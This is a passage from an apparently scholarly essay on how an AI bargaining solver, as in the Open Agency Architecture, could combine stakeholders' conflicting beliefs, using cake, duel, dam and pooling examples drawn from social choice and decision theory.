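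But no limit on betting does better in every case. In one of their examples, one cautious person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. Betting against each other leaves each with 60% of the goods if they guessed right and 40% if wrong. An even split is better for both only if the event's real chance is between 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one of them is better off with the bet, and nobody can know beforehand which one.

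## When unanimous agreement rests on contradictory beliefs

Alice and Bob both want the robot to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, but only because she is 90% sure it will be red and he is 90% sure it will be green. If either persuaded the other, the one persuaded would refuse the bet. It isn't obvious that a machine acting for both should carry out such an agreement.

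*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so a man prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel. At least one of them is badly wrong, but because both prefer the duel, an agent that always respects unanimity must rank it above no duel.

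Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the two men's agreement is no reason to hold the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. In his example, a bridge could connect a poor country with old traditions to its fast-modernising neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear. Everyone else welcomes it because they expect a little extra traffic and convenience, with the old way of life intact. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the country agrees, but Mongin thinks the organisation should give this agreement no weight.

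He argues that anyone deciding for a group needs reasons, and that a preference is not itself a reason. The decider may use only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them. If those reasons conflict, the decider has no basis for a decision without adding a principle of their own. This doesn't commit the decider to opposing the bridge either.

Mongin also shows that any difference in probabilities is enough to produce spurious agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect a red cake, but she is 90% sure and he is 80% sure. The robot could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give Alice the cake if it is red and the number is below 0.59. Otherwise, Bob would get it. Each would think they had a 53% chance of getting the cake, so both would prefer this to a fair coin toss. A powerful AI could turn almost every disagreement among its stakeholders into a bet they would all accept.

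People can agree spuriously about procedures too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes more than two thirds of voters agree with it. The Open Agency Architecture lets a weighted majority choose the procedure for voting on the solver's policy, so its stakeholders could make the same mistake.

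Mongin extends the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the old way of life to end but dislike making the poor more comfortable, because people who are better off may demand a political voice. The sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the old way of life. Both groups support the bridge, but Mongin would still give their agreement no weight.

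This goes too far for a machine that bargains. The two countries on the river accept the balanced dam policy for much the same kind of reason, since each gets something it wants and puts up with what the other wants. Dismissing their agreement would mean dismissing most treaties as well. Contradictory beliefs are a better reason for suspicion, because they can't all be true.

Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, extends Mongin's argument from people's reasons to the broader perspectives behind them. *Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) replies that preferences alone may be enough if the decider looks beyond the two options in question. A robot that knows only that Alice and Bob prefer the bet to an even split can't tell why. If it also knows that Alice would rather have a prize depend on red, and Bob on green, it can work out that their beliefs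 conflict. This solution gives up a standard condition of social choice theory, that a group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues let unanimity bind only where everyone agrees about the chances. They call a plan a lottery if all the stakeholders give the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. Agreement about any other plan doesn't bind it. For a group agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities, they prove that this condition holds exactly when

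P₀(E) = v₁P₁(E) + … + vₙPₙ(E) for every event E, and

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

P₀ and u₀ are the group's probabilities and utilities, the other P's and u's are the stakeholders', and b is a constant. The belief weights v₁ to vₙ add up to 1 and can differ from the utility weights a₁ to aₙ. The theorem by itself allows negative weights, or a single person with all the weight. Slightly stronger conditions, taken from Harsanyi and from Mongin's earlier work, make every weight positive, so the group's beliefs and utilities are each true weighted averages.

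The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's weighted sum again. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition never mentions a disputed probability. The proof has three steps:

1. Take an event that every stakeholder considers 50% likely. Each is indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event 50%.
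2. Suppose two events, F and G, have the same probability as each other for every stakeholder, but the group thinks F more likely. The theorem assumes that events divide as finely as we like, so there is another event whose probability, for everyone, is halfway between those of F and "not G". Every stakeholder gives it 50%, but the group gives it more, which contradicts the first step.
3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the stakeholders' probabilities for it. A similar argument shows that it must be a weighted sum of them.

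If Alice and Bob count equally, the robot halves the cake even though both prefer the bet. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed that a panel of experts could unanimously prefer one option while their average probabilities and utilities favoured another, and he thought the option favoured by the averages was the right one.

Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason to look for a way round the impossibility theorems. If nobody can combine everyone's preferences, a president might feel free to stop trying to represent minorities.

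Averaging extends to credal sets. Kurata and Nakamura describe a 2016 condition that requires the group to respect unanimity only when stakeholders value the relevant outcomes in the same way. Under this condition, each distribution in the group's credal set must be a weighted average of distributions from the stakeholders' sets. If Alice puts the chance of red between 60% and 90%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 50%, the group no longer has to give one of them zero weight and could use 55%, which neither finds plausible.

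However, averaging can fail when people know different things, as an example from Mongin shows. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both balls happen to be white. The robot asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. Alice knows that she drew one, so the total is even only if Bob did too, and she answers 10%. Bob gives the same answer for the same reason. The average is therefore 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so the robot should infer that both balls were white and the total is certainly even.

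*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that geometric averaging, which multiplies people's probabilities instead of adding them, avoids this error. Alice has ruled out every pair of draws in which hers was black, and Bob has done the same for his, so multiplying leaves only the possibility that both drew white. But the paper adds that people may disagree for reasons other than different information. Multiplying is then risky, because one person who wrongly rules something out rules it out for everyone.

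### Two tests for a bet

An averaging agent needs weights for everybody and ranks every plan. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask only whether one particular deal is a real improvement. A deal passes their test if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone it affects prefers it to the starting point, judging by their own beliefs.
2. There is some single belief such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the deal.

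The second condition allows people to disagree, as long as the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it has a 30% chance. He puts up the million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. If Barry shared Agnes's optimism, both would still want the deal, so it meets the condition.

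Awarding the cake by colour fails. If everyone gives red the same probability p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob.

| Shared chance of red | Bet's value to Alice | Bet's value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 |
| 67% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 33% | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 |

An even split is worth 20 to each. No single value of p makes the bet better than that for both, since p would have to be both above two thirds and below one third. On their original utility scales, the bet also lowers total utility from 40 to 30, whatever the colour.

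A solver could run the second part of the test without knowing anybody's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief supporting the deal exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the deal raises their weighted average utility in at least one state. With equal weights, awarding the cake by colour lowers Alice and Bob's average from 20 to 15 whether the cake is red or green, so no shared belief can support it.

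The shared belief can be one that nobody holds. The reasoning is that if two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and both might be. But this leaves a loophole. Suppose the world model includes a blue cake, which Alice and Bob both consider impossible, and the policy promises each of them a whole cake if it appears. If blue had a 50% chance, and red and green 25% each, the policy would be worth 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 22.5 to each of them, so the bet now passes. Whoever writes the world model would therefore have some power over the result, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires care about which states to include.

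Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest closing the loophole with a stricter test, which requires that everyone prefer the deal under each person's beliefs. Agnes and Barry still pass, but Alice and Bob fail with or without the blue cake, because by Alice's beliefs the bet leaves Bob with 3 instead of 20. By contrast, Gilboa and Samuelson's *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* argues that the original test may be too narrow for people who do not reason with exact probabilities.

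The no-betting test can rule out a bet as an improvement, but it can't show that the bet is worse than no bet. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) wanted a criterion that could. They tell the story of a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz was 90% sure it did, and Wilson was 90% sure it didn't. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

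Their *belief-neutral* criterion treats every mixture of the stakeholders' beliefs as reasonable, so in the cake example any probability of red from 10% to 90% is reasonable. In one version, a planner gives each person's utility a weight, and one plan is inferior to another if its expected weighted total is lower under every reasonable belief. The bet is inferior to an even split as long as neither Alice nor Bob has more than about 71% of the weight. Choosing these weights requires comparing people's utilities, which bargaining rules avoid.

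The other version needs no weights. A plan is inefficient if, for each reasonable belief, when everyone's prospects are judged by that belief, some other plan would be better for one person and no worse for anyone. If red has a 90% chance, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour and give Alice the whole cake with 70% probability, halving it otherwise. That is still worth 27 to Alice but is worth 6 to Bob. A similar improvement exists for every other chance of red, so the bet is inefficient. The even split is efficient under all of these beliefs.

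The criterion often gives no answer. Suppose Wilson had been 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous, and that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. Cutting the pillow open would then be worthwhile by his beliefs and wasteful by Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. Many disagreements about a powerful AI are probably like this one, because stakeholders disagree about both whether an action is useful and who will gain from it.

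### Whose beliefs should judge a deal

If Alice and Bob have already agreed to the bet, the no-betting test gives no reason to undo it, since both still prefer it to an even split. The belief-neutral criterion favours the even split even though both would object. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic. They defend it by extending the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. By Alice's own beliefs, the bet gains her 7 and costs Bob 17. By Bob's, it gains him 7 and costs her 17. So each expects to profit from a larger loss to the other. (The three economists couldn't agree on whether to call this an externality, the usual term for a cost imposed on other people.)

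But Bob knows that Alice thinks the risk will ruin him, and he has agreed to take it anyway. Critch and Russell's theory covers disagreements that persist after people know each other's views and that the machine cannot mediate. Overruling people at that stage means overruling a considered judgement. It is also harder to justify on the grounds that Brunnermeier and colleagues give, because their planner must be sure that some people have distorted beliefs, for instance through overconfidence. They set aside people who reason well from different priors, such as the stakeholders in Critch's theory.

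A more radical defence of the bet treats beliefs like tastes. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana. One would give two bananas for an apple, and the other would give two apples for a banana, so they swap. Gilboa and colleagues compare them with Ann and Bill, who each have a dollar and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third. The swap and the bet are mathematically identical. If probabilities are only part of a formula that describes people's choices, nobody has grounds to praise the swap and question the bet.

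Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but reject it. People ask experts for probabilities, not for tastes, and next year's oil price can be evidence against Ann's belief or Bill's, while nothing can be evidence against a liking for apples. They are right that beliefs can be mistaken, but that doesn't mean the machine knows whose belief is mistaken, or that people lose the right to act on their own beliefs.

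That right is weaker when the stakeholder is an institution. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending an individual's freedom to bet, but not a pension fund's freedom to bet its members' savings on an eccentric forecast. They suggest that regulators could require such funds to produce a shared belief under which no party loses from a trade. Most stakeholders in designs for powerful AI are states or companies, which would be betting with other people's futures. A citizen who disagrees with the government's forecast has not accepted the bet as Bob has.

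Bets can also be useful because they encourage people to gather information. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe markets in which people gather too little information because it is expensive to gather and prices reveal it to everyone else for free. Traders gather more when they disagree and hope to profit from the disagreement. Stakeholders whose control weights depend on their forecasts would have a similar incentive to study the world before launch.

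The most practical argument, and Critch's starting point, is that stakeholders can refuse a deal that looks bad by their own beliefs and build competing machines. But an arms race between two nations that are both sure of winning is like the duel. If it has the same values, each nation expects 0.1 from racing. If a shared AI would be worth 0.05 to each, both would choose to race, even though the race's total value is −4 whoever wins.

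The deal could also include a side bet on the results of the AI's first tests, which would move 0.1 from the nation that predicts wrongly to the one that predicts correctly. If each is 85% sure of its prediction, each expects 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.12 from the deal, and both will sign. On its own, the side bet fails the no-betting test, because it takes from one nation exactly what it gives the other. But the whole deal passes when compared with the race, because if both nations thought they had even chances in the race and in the side bet, the deal would be worth 0.05 to each and the race −2. If designers removed the side bet because the nations' agreement to it was spurious, the nations would unanimously choose the race instead.

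## One shared world model or each stakeholder's own beliefs

A bargaining solver compares policies by their expected utility to each stakeholder. The preference models supply the utilities, but whoever programs the solver has to decide where to get the probabilities. Alice and Bob's robot halves the cake if the solver applies one forecast to everybody, but bets the cake on the colour if the solver calculates each person's expected utility from that person's own forecast. davidad's one-sentence description of the solver mentions the utility of each policy to each stakeholder, but not whose beliefs go into the calculation.

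### What davidad and his programme proposed

In 2022, davidad described one world model that all the stakeholders would review. He hoped that people could understand all of it, the way they understand existing science. If an AI learned something that the reviewers couldn't follow, the designers would leave it out of the model. The version-control system would record where reviewers agree to disagree, but he didn't explain what the solver should do with these disagreements. Perhaps they only make the model broader. The model uses credal sets, so it is a large class of models, and two incompatible flood forecasts could both belong to it.

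davidad went further in April 2023, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, where the system elicits "even differing world-models" from stakeholders before it bargains. Kolly and Segerie's main text still has a unified model that humans check line by line. They expect it to look more like a collection of theories, but only because the sciences contain competing ones, and none of these belongs to a particular stakeholder. In August 2023, davidad returned to the more radical idea and proposed accepting different models from all stakeholders.

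David Dalrymple's documents for ARIA favour a shared model. In his 2024 thesis, he wants teams of humans to audit the models, which then serve as "ground truth" about what might happen. In his call for proposals that April, groups of humans and AIs build the models together. Its most ambitious goal is a "coherent composite of models" covering every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of safeguarding AIs would use it to check each other and all other AIs. Separate national models would make that difficult, because an AI could pass under one country's model and fail under another's.

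*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the following month, is less restrictive. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one whose guarantee rests on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, but doesn't assign any of these models to a stakeholder. The public has a say through the safety specification, ideally based on collective deliberation about acceptable risks.

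When Dalrymple asked social scientists for bargaining methods in October 2024, he listed differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences, but not in beliefs about facts. Ammann's 2026 version of his thesis lists the same differences. It also describes a planned database in which models can branch and merge. When two versions clash, the database would identify the violated constraint. It could store one country's flood forecast next to its neighbour's, but the designers would still need a rule for using the two forecasts.

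### Four rules for one cake

The table applies four possible rules to the cake, using the Nash rule with a fallback of zero. An even split is worth 20 to each person, so its Nash product is 400.

| Source of the probabilities | Chance of red the solver uses | Bet's value to each | Bet's Nash product | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one agreed model | 50%, for example | 15 | 225 | halves the cake |
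| each person's own model | 90% for Alice, 10% for Bob | 27 | 729 | bets |
| pooled beliefs | 50% | 15 | 225 | halves the cake |
| credal set, worst case | anything from 10% to 90% | 3 | 9 | halves the cake |

Any other single probability would also lead to an even split. If everyone uses the same chance p of red, each person's expected utility from a policy is an average of their utilities with a red cake and a green cake, and the weights are the same for both people. A lottery over ways of dividing a single cake could produce the same pair of expected utilities, and the product of those two utilities is never above 400 for such a lottery.

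To get one agreed model, stakeholders' experts submit data and theories, AI modellers formalise them, and reviewers argue until one version remains. The solver calculates everybody's expected utilities from that version. The argument may never end, or it may end in a compromise that nobody believes. It may also end in sincere agreement on something false, with no rival forecast left to expose the mistake. In a 2025 call, Dalrymple asked for software that checks, while an AI is running, whether incoming observations fit the model. Such software would detect a river rising higher than the model allows, but if the model were accurate in ordinary years and wrong about droughts, it wouldn't detect the error until a drought came.

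With separate world models, each stakeholder submits probabilities along with a preference model, and the control weights shift after launch as Critch's theorem requires. A stakeholder's bad forecast no longer distorts the solver's estimate of what the others want, but that stakeholder can lose nearly all of their influence because of it.

Critch's theory assumes that stakeholders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He left it to later work to find a way to get them to that point or to do without the assumption. The Open Agency Architecture's review process could help, because a public record of where stakeholders agree to disagree is close to what he needs.

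### Pooling forecasts

A solver can also combine the stakeholders' forecasts into one. Linear pooling is the weighted average of beliefs that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler arrived at. Geometric pooling multiplies the stakeholders' probabilities for each possible outcome s, after raising each to the power of that stakeholder's weight v:

P(s) = P₁(s)^v₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^vₙ ÷ Z.

The weights add up to 1 in both methods, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Alice's and Bob's forecasts for red are symmetric around 50%, so with equal weights both methods give red a 50% chance.

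The methods differ when new evidence arrives. In the earlier river example, the upstream country gave light snow a 20% chance and the downstream country 60%. After light snow, they put the chance of a dry summer at 30% and 80%. Suppose the AI pools their forecasts with equal weight before it measures the snow. Linear pooling gives light snow a 40% chance, and light snow followed by a dry summer a chance of (0.06 + 0.48) ÷ 2 = 27%. Once the AI sees light snow, it puts the chance of a dry summer at 0.27 ÷ 0.40 = 67.5%. If it had waited and averaged the countries' updated forecasts, it would have got 55%. An AI with instructions to save water whenever a dry summer is at least 60% likely would save it if it pooled the forecasts before measuring the snow, but not if it pooled them afterward.

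Geometric pooling gives 56.7% whether the stakeholders pool or update first, because it commutes with Bayesian updating. When a stakeholder learns that the snow is light, they divide their probabilities for all the remaining outcomes by the same number, and Z cancels that division.

Linear pooling before or after updating gives the same answer only if the weights change too. The downstream country had thought light snow three times as likely as the other country had, so its weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.75, making the pooled forecast 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 80% = 67.5%. Critch's control weights change in the same way, but the pooling weights affect only the forecast. A designer could therefore give stakeholders who predict well more influence over what the AI believes, while keeping everyone's influence over its goals fixed.

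Geometric pooling has a serious drawback for safety. Suppose Alice and Bob each think the cake has a 1% chance of being poisoned. Alice gives a safe red cake 98% and a safe green one 1%, while Bob gives them 1% and 98%. Multiplying their probabilities sharply reduces the weight on each safe outcome, because either Alice or Bob considers it very unlikely. After rescaling, the chance of poison is 4.8%, almost five times what either person believes, whereas linear pooling keeps it at 1%.

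The geometric result also depends on how much detail the model contains. If the AI pools only the two countries' snow forecasts, light snow has a 38% chance. If it pools their joint forecasts for snow and summer, and their summer forecasts differ only after light snow, that chance falls to 35%. Whoever chooses the level of detail can therefore change the snow forecast without any new evidence about snow.

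### Judging by the worst case

A credal set avoids choosing a single number. The value of a policy π to stakeholder i is

Vᵢ(π) = the minimum of E_P[Uᵢ | π] over every distribution P in the set,

which is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives them. Several mathematicians have invented versions of this idea independently. davidad uses the version from infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that extends ordinary probability to such sets.

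Dalrymple needs more than ordinary probabilities because there is no natural way to assign them to some sets of possibilities. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a financial crash, which a model of share prices has to allow for even if nobody can say how likely it is. But a credal set gives no protection against events that the modellers haven't thought of.

Choosing how broad to make the set of models is difficult. Nate Soares wrote in his summary under davidad's post that the set has to contain a model that would expose whatever a dangerous AI was trying to hide. But it can't be so broad that every useful policy fails in some far-fetched scenario. Soares thought that if the approach worked at full size, somebody should be able to build a much smaller example, and he reported that davidad agreed.

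The bet's value of 3 to each person relies on two different forecasts, a 10% chance of red for Alice and a 90% chance for Bob. No single forecast makes the bet that bad for both, because somebody always gets a whole cake. Using two forecasts doesn't change the decision about the cake, since an even split also beats the bet under any forecast applied to both people, but it can reverse the decision in other cases.

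Suppose only one of the two countries will get rain this year, and the chance that it is the upstream one is between 10% and 90%. One dam policy is worth 30 to the country that gets the rain and 10 to the other. A fixed schedule is worth 15 to each. If the solver uses the least favourable forecast for each country, the first policy is worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 to each, so the solver chooses the fixed schedule. But if it calculates the Nash product for each forecast and then takes the lowest, the first policy scores 12 × 28 = 336 and the schedule scores 15 × 15 = 225, so it chooses the first policy. Designers who choose a credal set therefore also have to decide whether to take the worst case for each country or for the Nash product.

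An AI that keeps recalculating its worst case can abandon a good plan. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin, then gives Alice the cake if the coin is heads and the cake is red, or if the coin is tails and the cake is green. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of the cake whatever the probability of red, so the plan is worth 15 to her. After heads, she gets the cake only if it is red, which may have a chance of just 10%, so the plan is worth 3 in the worst case. After tails, she gets it only if it is green, which may also have a chance of just 10%, so the worst case is again 3. If the robot could instead give Alice something worth 10, it would prefer the plan before the toss and drop it afterwards, however the coin landed. A solver that evaluates complete policies avoids this, as long as the AI follows the chosen policy instead of solving the problem again halfway through.

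### What each rule costs

Of the four options, only separate models guarantee Pareto optimality by the stakeholders' own beliefs. The other three leave Alice and Bob each 7 worse off by their own estimates.

A shared credal set is the best of the four for proving that a policy is safe. Dalrymple gives the example of a specification that requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. His April 2024 call requires such a limit to hold for every model in the class. Such a proof should satisfy any stakeholder whose own model belongs to the class. It also covers every linear pool of those models, since an average of numbers below the limit is also below the limit. It doesn't cover geometric pools, as the poisoned cake example shows.

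With separate models, a checker could produce one proof for each stakeholder, but the designers would have to decide what to do when the proofs disagree. If the upstream country's model estimates the risk at 1 in a million and the downstream country's estimates it at 1 in 100, requiring both proofs to pass gives the downstream country a veto. A credal set containing both models would have the same effect. Letting control weights decide would be reckless, because a country's fears of a flood would count for less after it had predicted a few water levels badly.

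Each option also gives stakeholders a different way to manipulate the result. Whoever controls the review of a single model can bias the forecast for everyone. With a credal set, a stakeholder who wants to stop a policy only has to get reviewers to accept one model in which the policy fails. If the downstream country adds a model in which the power-first policy has a 50% chance of bursting a dam and leaving both countries with nothing, it halves that policy's worst-case value. A linear pool that gave this model a weight of 1% would lower the policy's value by only 0.5%. Separate models reward anyone who can influence what the machine observes, such as a country that can make its predictions about the river come true by opening a sluice by hand.

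A shared forecast may also fail to keep stakeholders in the project. Dalrymple's thesis includes a small game in which two players each choose between safe and mainstream AI, and both put the chance of an accident with mainstream AI at 50%. Each expects a payoff of 0.66 if both choose safe AI, and 0.51 from switching to mainstream AI alone, so neither wants to break an agreement to choose safe AI. If one player instead puts the chance of an accident at 20%, that player expects about 0.79 from breaking the agreement. The agreement holds only if both put the chance above about 34%.

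A shared model with an estimate of 50% won't help if the sceptical player doesn't believe it. Separate models leave room for a deal that offers the sceptic more control if early tests go well, which the sceptic will value more than the other player does. The offer would have to be worth at least 0.13 to the sceptic. Stakeholders who worry about losing such bets might still prefer a shared model, particularly if they suspect a rival has better forecasters.

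A single shared model takes the least computation, because the solver can use the same predicted futures for everybody and only has to score them differently. Separate models and linear pooling both require predictions from every stakeholder's model. Geometric pooling takes even more computation, since calculating the normalizing constant Z exactly requires a sum over every possible outcome, and 30 yes-or-no questions already have about a billion combinations of answers. A credal set can take just as much if the worst case may change from day to day. Only two extreme forecasts for each of 30 days also produce about a billion sequences, although branch and bound might eliminate most of them in groups.

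In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size and weren't sure an AI could feasibly be trained on one. They also reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the theory, which is a difficulty because many experts are supposed to check the model.

In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple says that such a model would let a computer check a proof that, for instance, the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, and that people are mistaken to think it would have to predict the weather 15 years ahead. An AI could find the proof, which might be too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as people could audit the scientific assumptions behind it. He expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027. Such proofs greatly reduce the need for simulation, but a bargaining solver also has to rank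 policies, and a proof that a policy is safe doesn't show how much the policy is worth to each country.

### Mixing the options

Stakeholders could share the parts of the model they agree on and keep their own forecasts for the rest. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple argues that science already has roughly the right answers at the scale of human infrastructure. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those answers with AI help. That science covers how fast water flows through an open gate, but not whether a neighbouring government will keep a treaty, which is the kind of question stakeholders are likely to disagree about.

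For the river, the shared part would predict what each dam policy does in a dry summer and in a wet one. Each country would then supply its own probability of a dry summer:

Eᵢ = Σ Qᵢ(z) × Uᵢ(π, z).

Here z is a possible answer to the contested question, Qᵢ(z) is the probability country i assigns to z, and Uᵢ(π, z) is country i's expected utility from policy π if z is correct, according to the shared model. An observation changes the control weights only if the countries' contested forecasts gave it different probabilities. Safety proofs also become simpler. If a dam has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting whether the summer is dry or wet, neither country's forecast can push the risk above that limit.

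The designers would have to prove that the limit holds for every combination of contested answers, including those that most stakeholders think absurd. Ten contested yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, and some of these may leave no safe policy. The designers would also have to show that the stakeholders agree on everything in the shared part.

Stakeholders would also negotiate over which facts count as shared science and which as contested. The robot halves the cake if the cake's colour counts as shared science, but bets if it counts as contested. A stakeholder who hopes to win a bet has a reason to call a fact contested. A majority that wants to prevent the bet could dismiss that stakeholder's forecast as bad science.

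Another mixture uses a shared credal set to decide which policies are safe enough, then uses each stakeholder's own beliefs to bargain over those that pass. This looks like the most promising combination, because the bargaining can't weaken the protection against harm, and stakeholders still get a deal they value by their own beliefs. If going without cake doesn't count as a harm, Alice and Bob get their bet. If it does, and nobody may face more than a 50% chance of it under any forecast in the set, the bet fails, since either of them could have a 90% chance of getting nothing. But the robot could make the bet with a probability of five ninths and halve the cake otherwise. That keeps each person's chance of getting nothing at or below 50%, and Alice and Bob each expect 23.9, which is more than they would get from an even split.

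This design would still need an argument that the credal set covers every danger that stakeholders have good reason to fear. If the reviewers leave out a country's model, that country may regard an approved policy as a threat, but if they let in every submitted model, perhaps no policy will pass.

Stakeholders who can't give exact probabilities could also each submit their own credal set, and the solver could evaluate each stakeholder's payoff by the worst case in that set. Under the Nash rule with a fallback of zero, the bet would beat an even split only if Alice's lowest probability for red multiplied by Bob's lowest probability for green exceeded four ninths. Lowest probabilities of 80% each would be enough, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but 60% each would not. This would exclude bets that depend on false precision but still allow those based on firm disagreement. The designers would still need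 a new rule for shifting the control weights, because Critch's theorem applies only to exact probabilities.

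## Private information and the incentive to misreport

A solver that uses stakeholders' own beliefs has to get those beliefs from the stakeholders. In the cake example, Alice and Bob have heard each other out and neither has changed their mind. Critch also requires their opinions to be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. Rival states may never reach common knowledge, though two people who trust each other reach it as soon as they share their opinions.

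### Why lasting disagreement is strange

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

The proof starts with all the possibilities that Alice and Bob have not jointly ruled out. What Alice has learned sorts them into groups, and she knows which group the truth is in. Since her 90% is common knowledge, she would give red a 90% chance in every group. Red therefore has a 90% chance across all the groups together under the shared prior. Bob's evidence sorts the same possibilities into different groups, and the same reasoning gives red a 10% chance, which is a contradiction because a single prior can't give both numbers.

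Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. One of Aumann's examples has four equally likely cakes, numbered 1 to 4, of which 1 and 4 are red. Alice learns whether the cake is one of the first two or the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is cake 4. If cake 1 arrives, Alice puts the probability of red at one half and Bob puts it at one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the disagreement persists because Bob thinks the cake might be number 3, in which case Alice wouldn't know his estimate. They can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn. Bob announces one third, which rules out cake 4. Alice repeats one half, which rules out cake 3, since she would have dropped to zero if that cake had arrived. Bob then moves to one half.

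People who want to bet against each other forever must therefore have different priors, unless another of the theorem's assumptions fails. John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs. Aumann thought his result might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly, but he noted that they may also suspect each other of biased reasoning. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and that they have common knowledge that both update it in the standard way.

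### Evidence that only one side has

The source of a disagreement matters a great deal when a machine shifts control weights. Suppose Alice and Bob both started out 50% sure the cake was red, and each then got a private tip from a different baker who is right 90% of the time. Alice's baker said red and Bob's said green. They would report 90% and 10%, the same beliefs as before, and the robot would bet the cake on its colour. But the bet would look efficient only because each had seen just half the evidence. If they compared tips, the two would cancel out, and both would return to 50% and prefer an even split.

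Bob's eagerness to bet should make Alice wonder what he has heard. But from a reported probability alone, she can't tell how much evidence is behind it or how much to adjust her own estimate. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out knowing nothing about a coin's bias. Someone who has then seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail.

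Critch suggests that stakeholders might trade control for information. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every doubling of the robot's help equally. A robot that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities will then divide its day in proportion to their weights, so equal weights give them 12 hours each. Bob knows a trick that would let the robot do Alice's jobs twice as fast. If she cuts her weight to 0.4 in exchange for it, she gets 9.6 hours that do the work of 19.2, and Bob gets 14.4 hours. She would gain from any deal that left her weight above 0.25. However, she has to agree on how much weight to give up before she has seen the trick.

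Critch also proposes that each stakeholder state how their belief would depend on the other's, so that a program can find a pair of beliefs that neither wants to change. If Alice would settle halfway between her 90% and Bob's final belief, and Bob would do the same from his 10%, the only stable pair is 63% and 37%. The bet is then worth 19 to each, so they would split the cake. But if each is willing to adopt the other's view entirely, any probability they share is stable, and the method doesn't determine which one to use. He lists the problem of multiple solutions as an open question.

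### Overstated fallbacks and invented tastes

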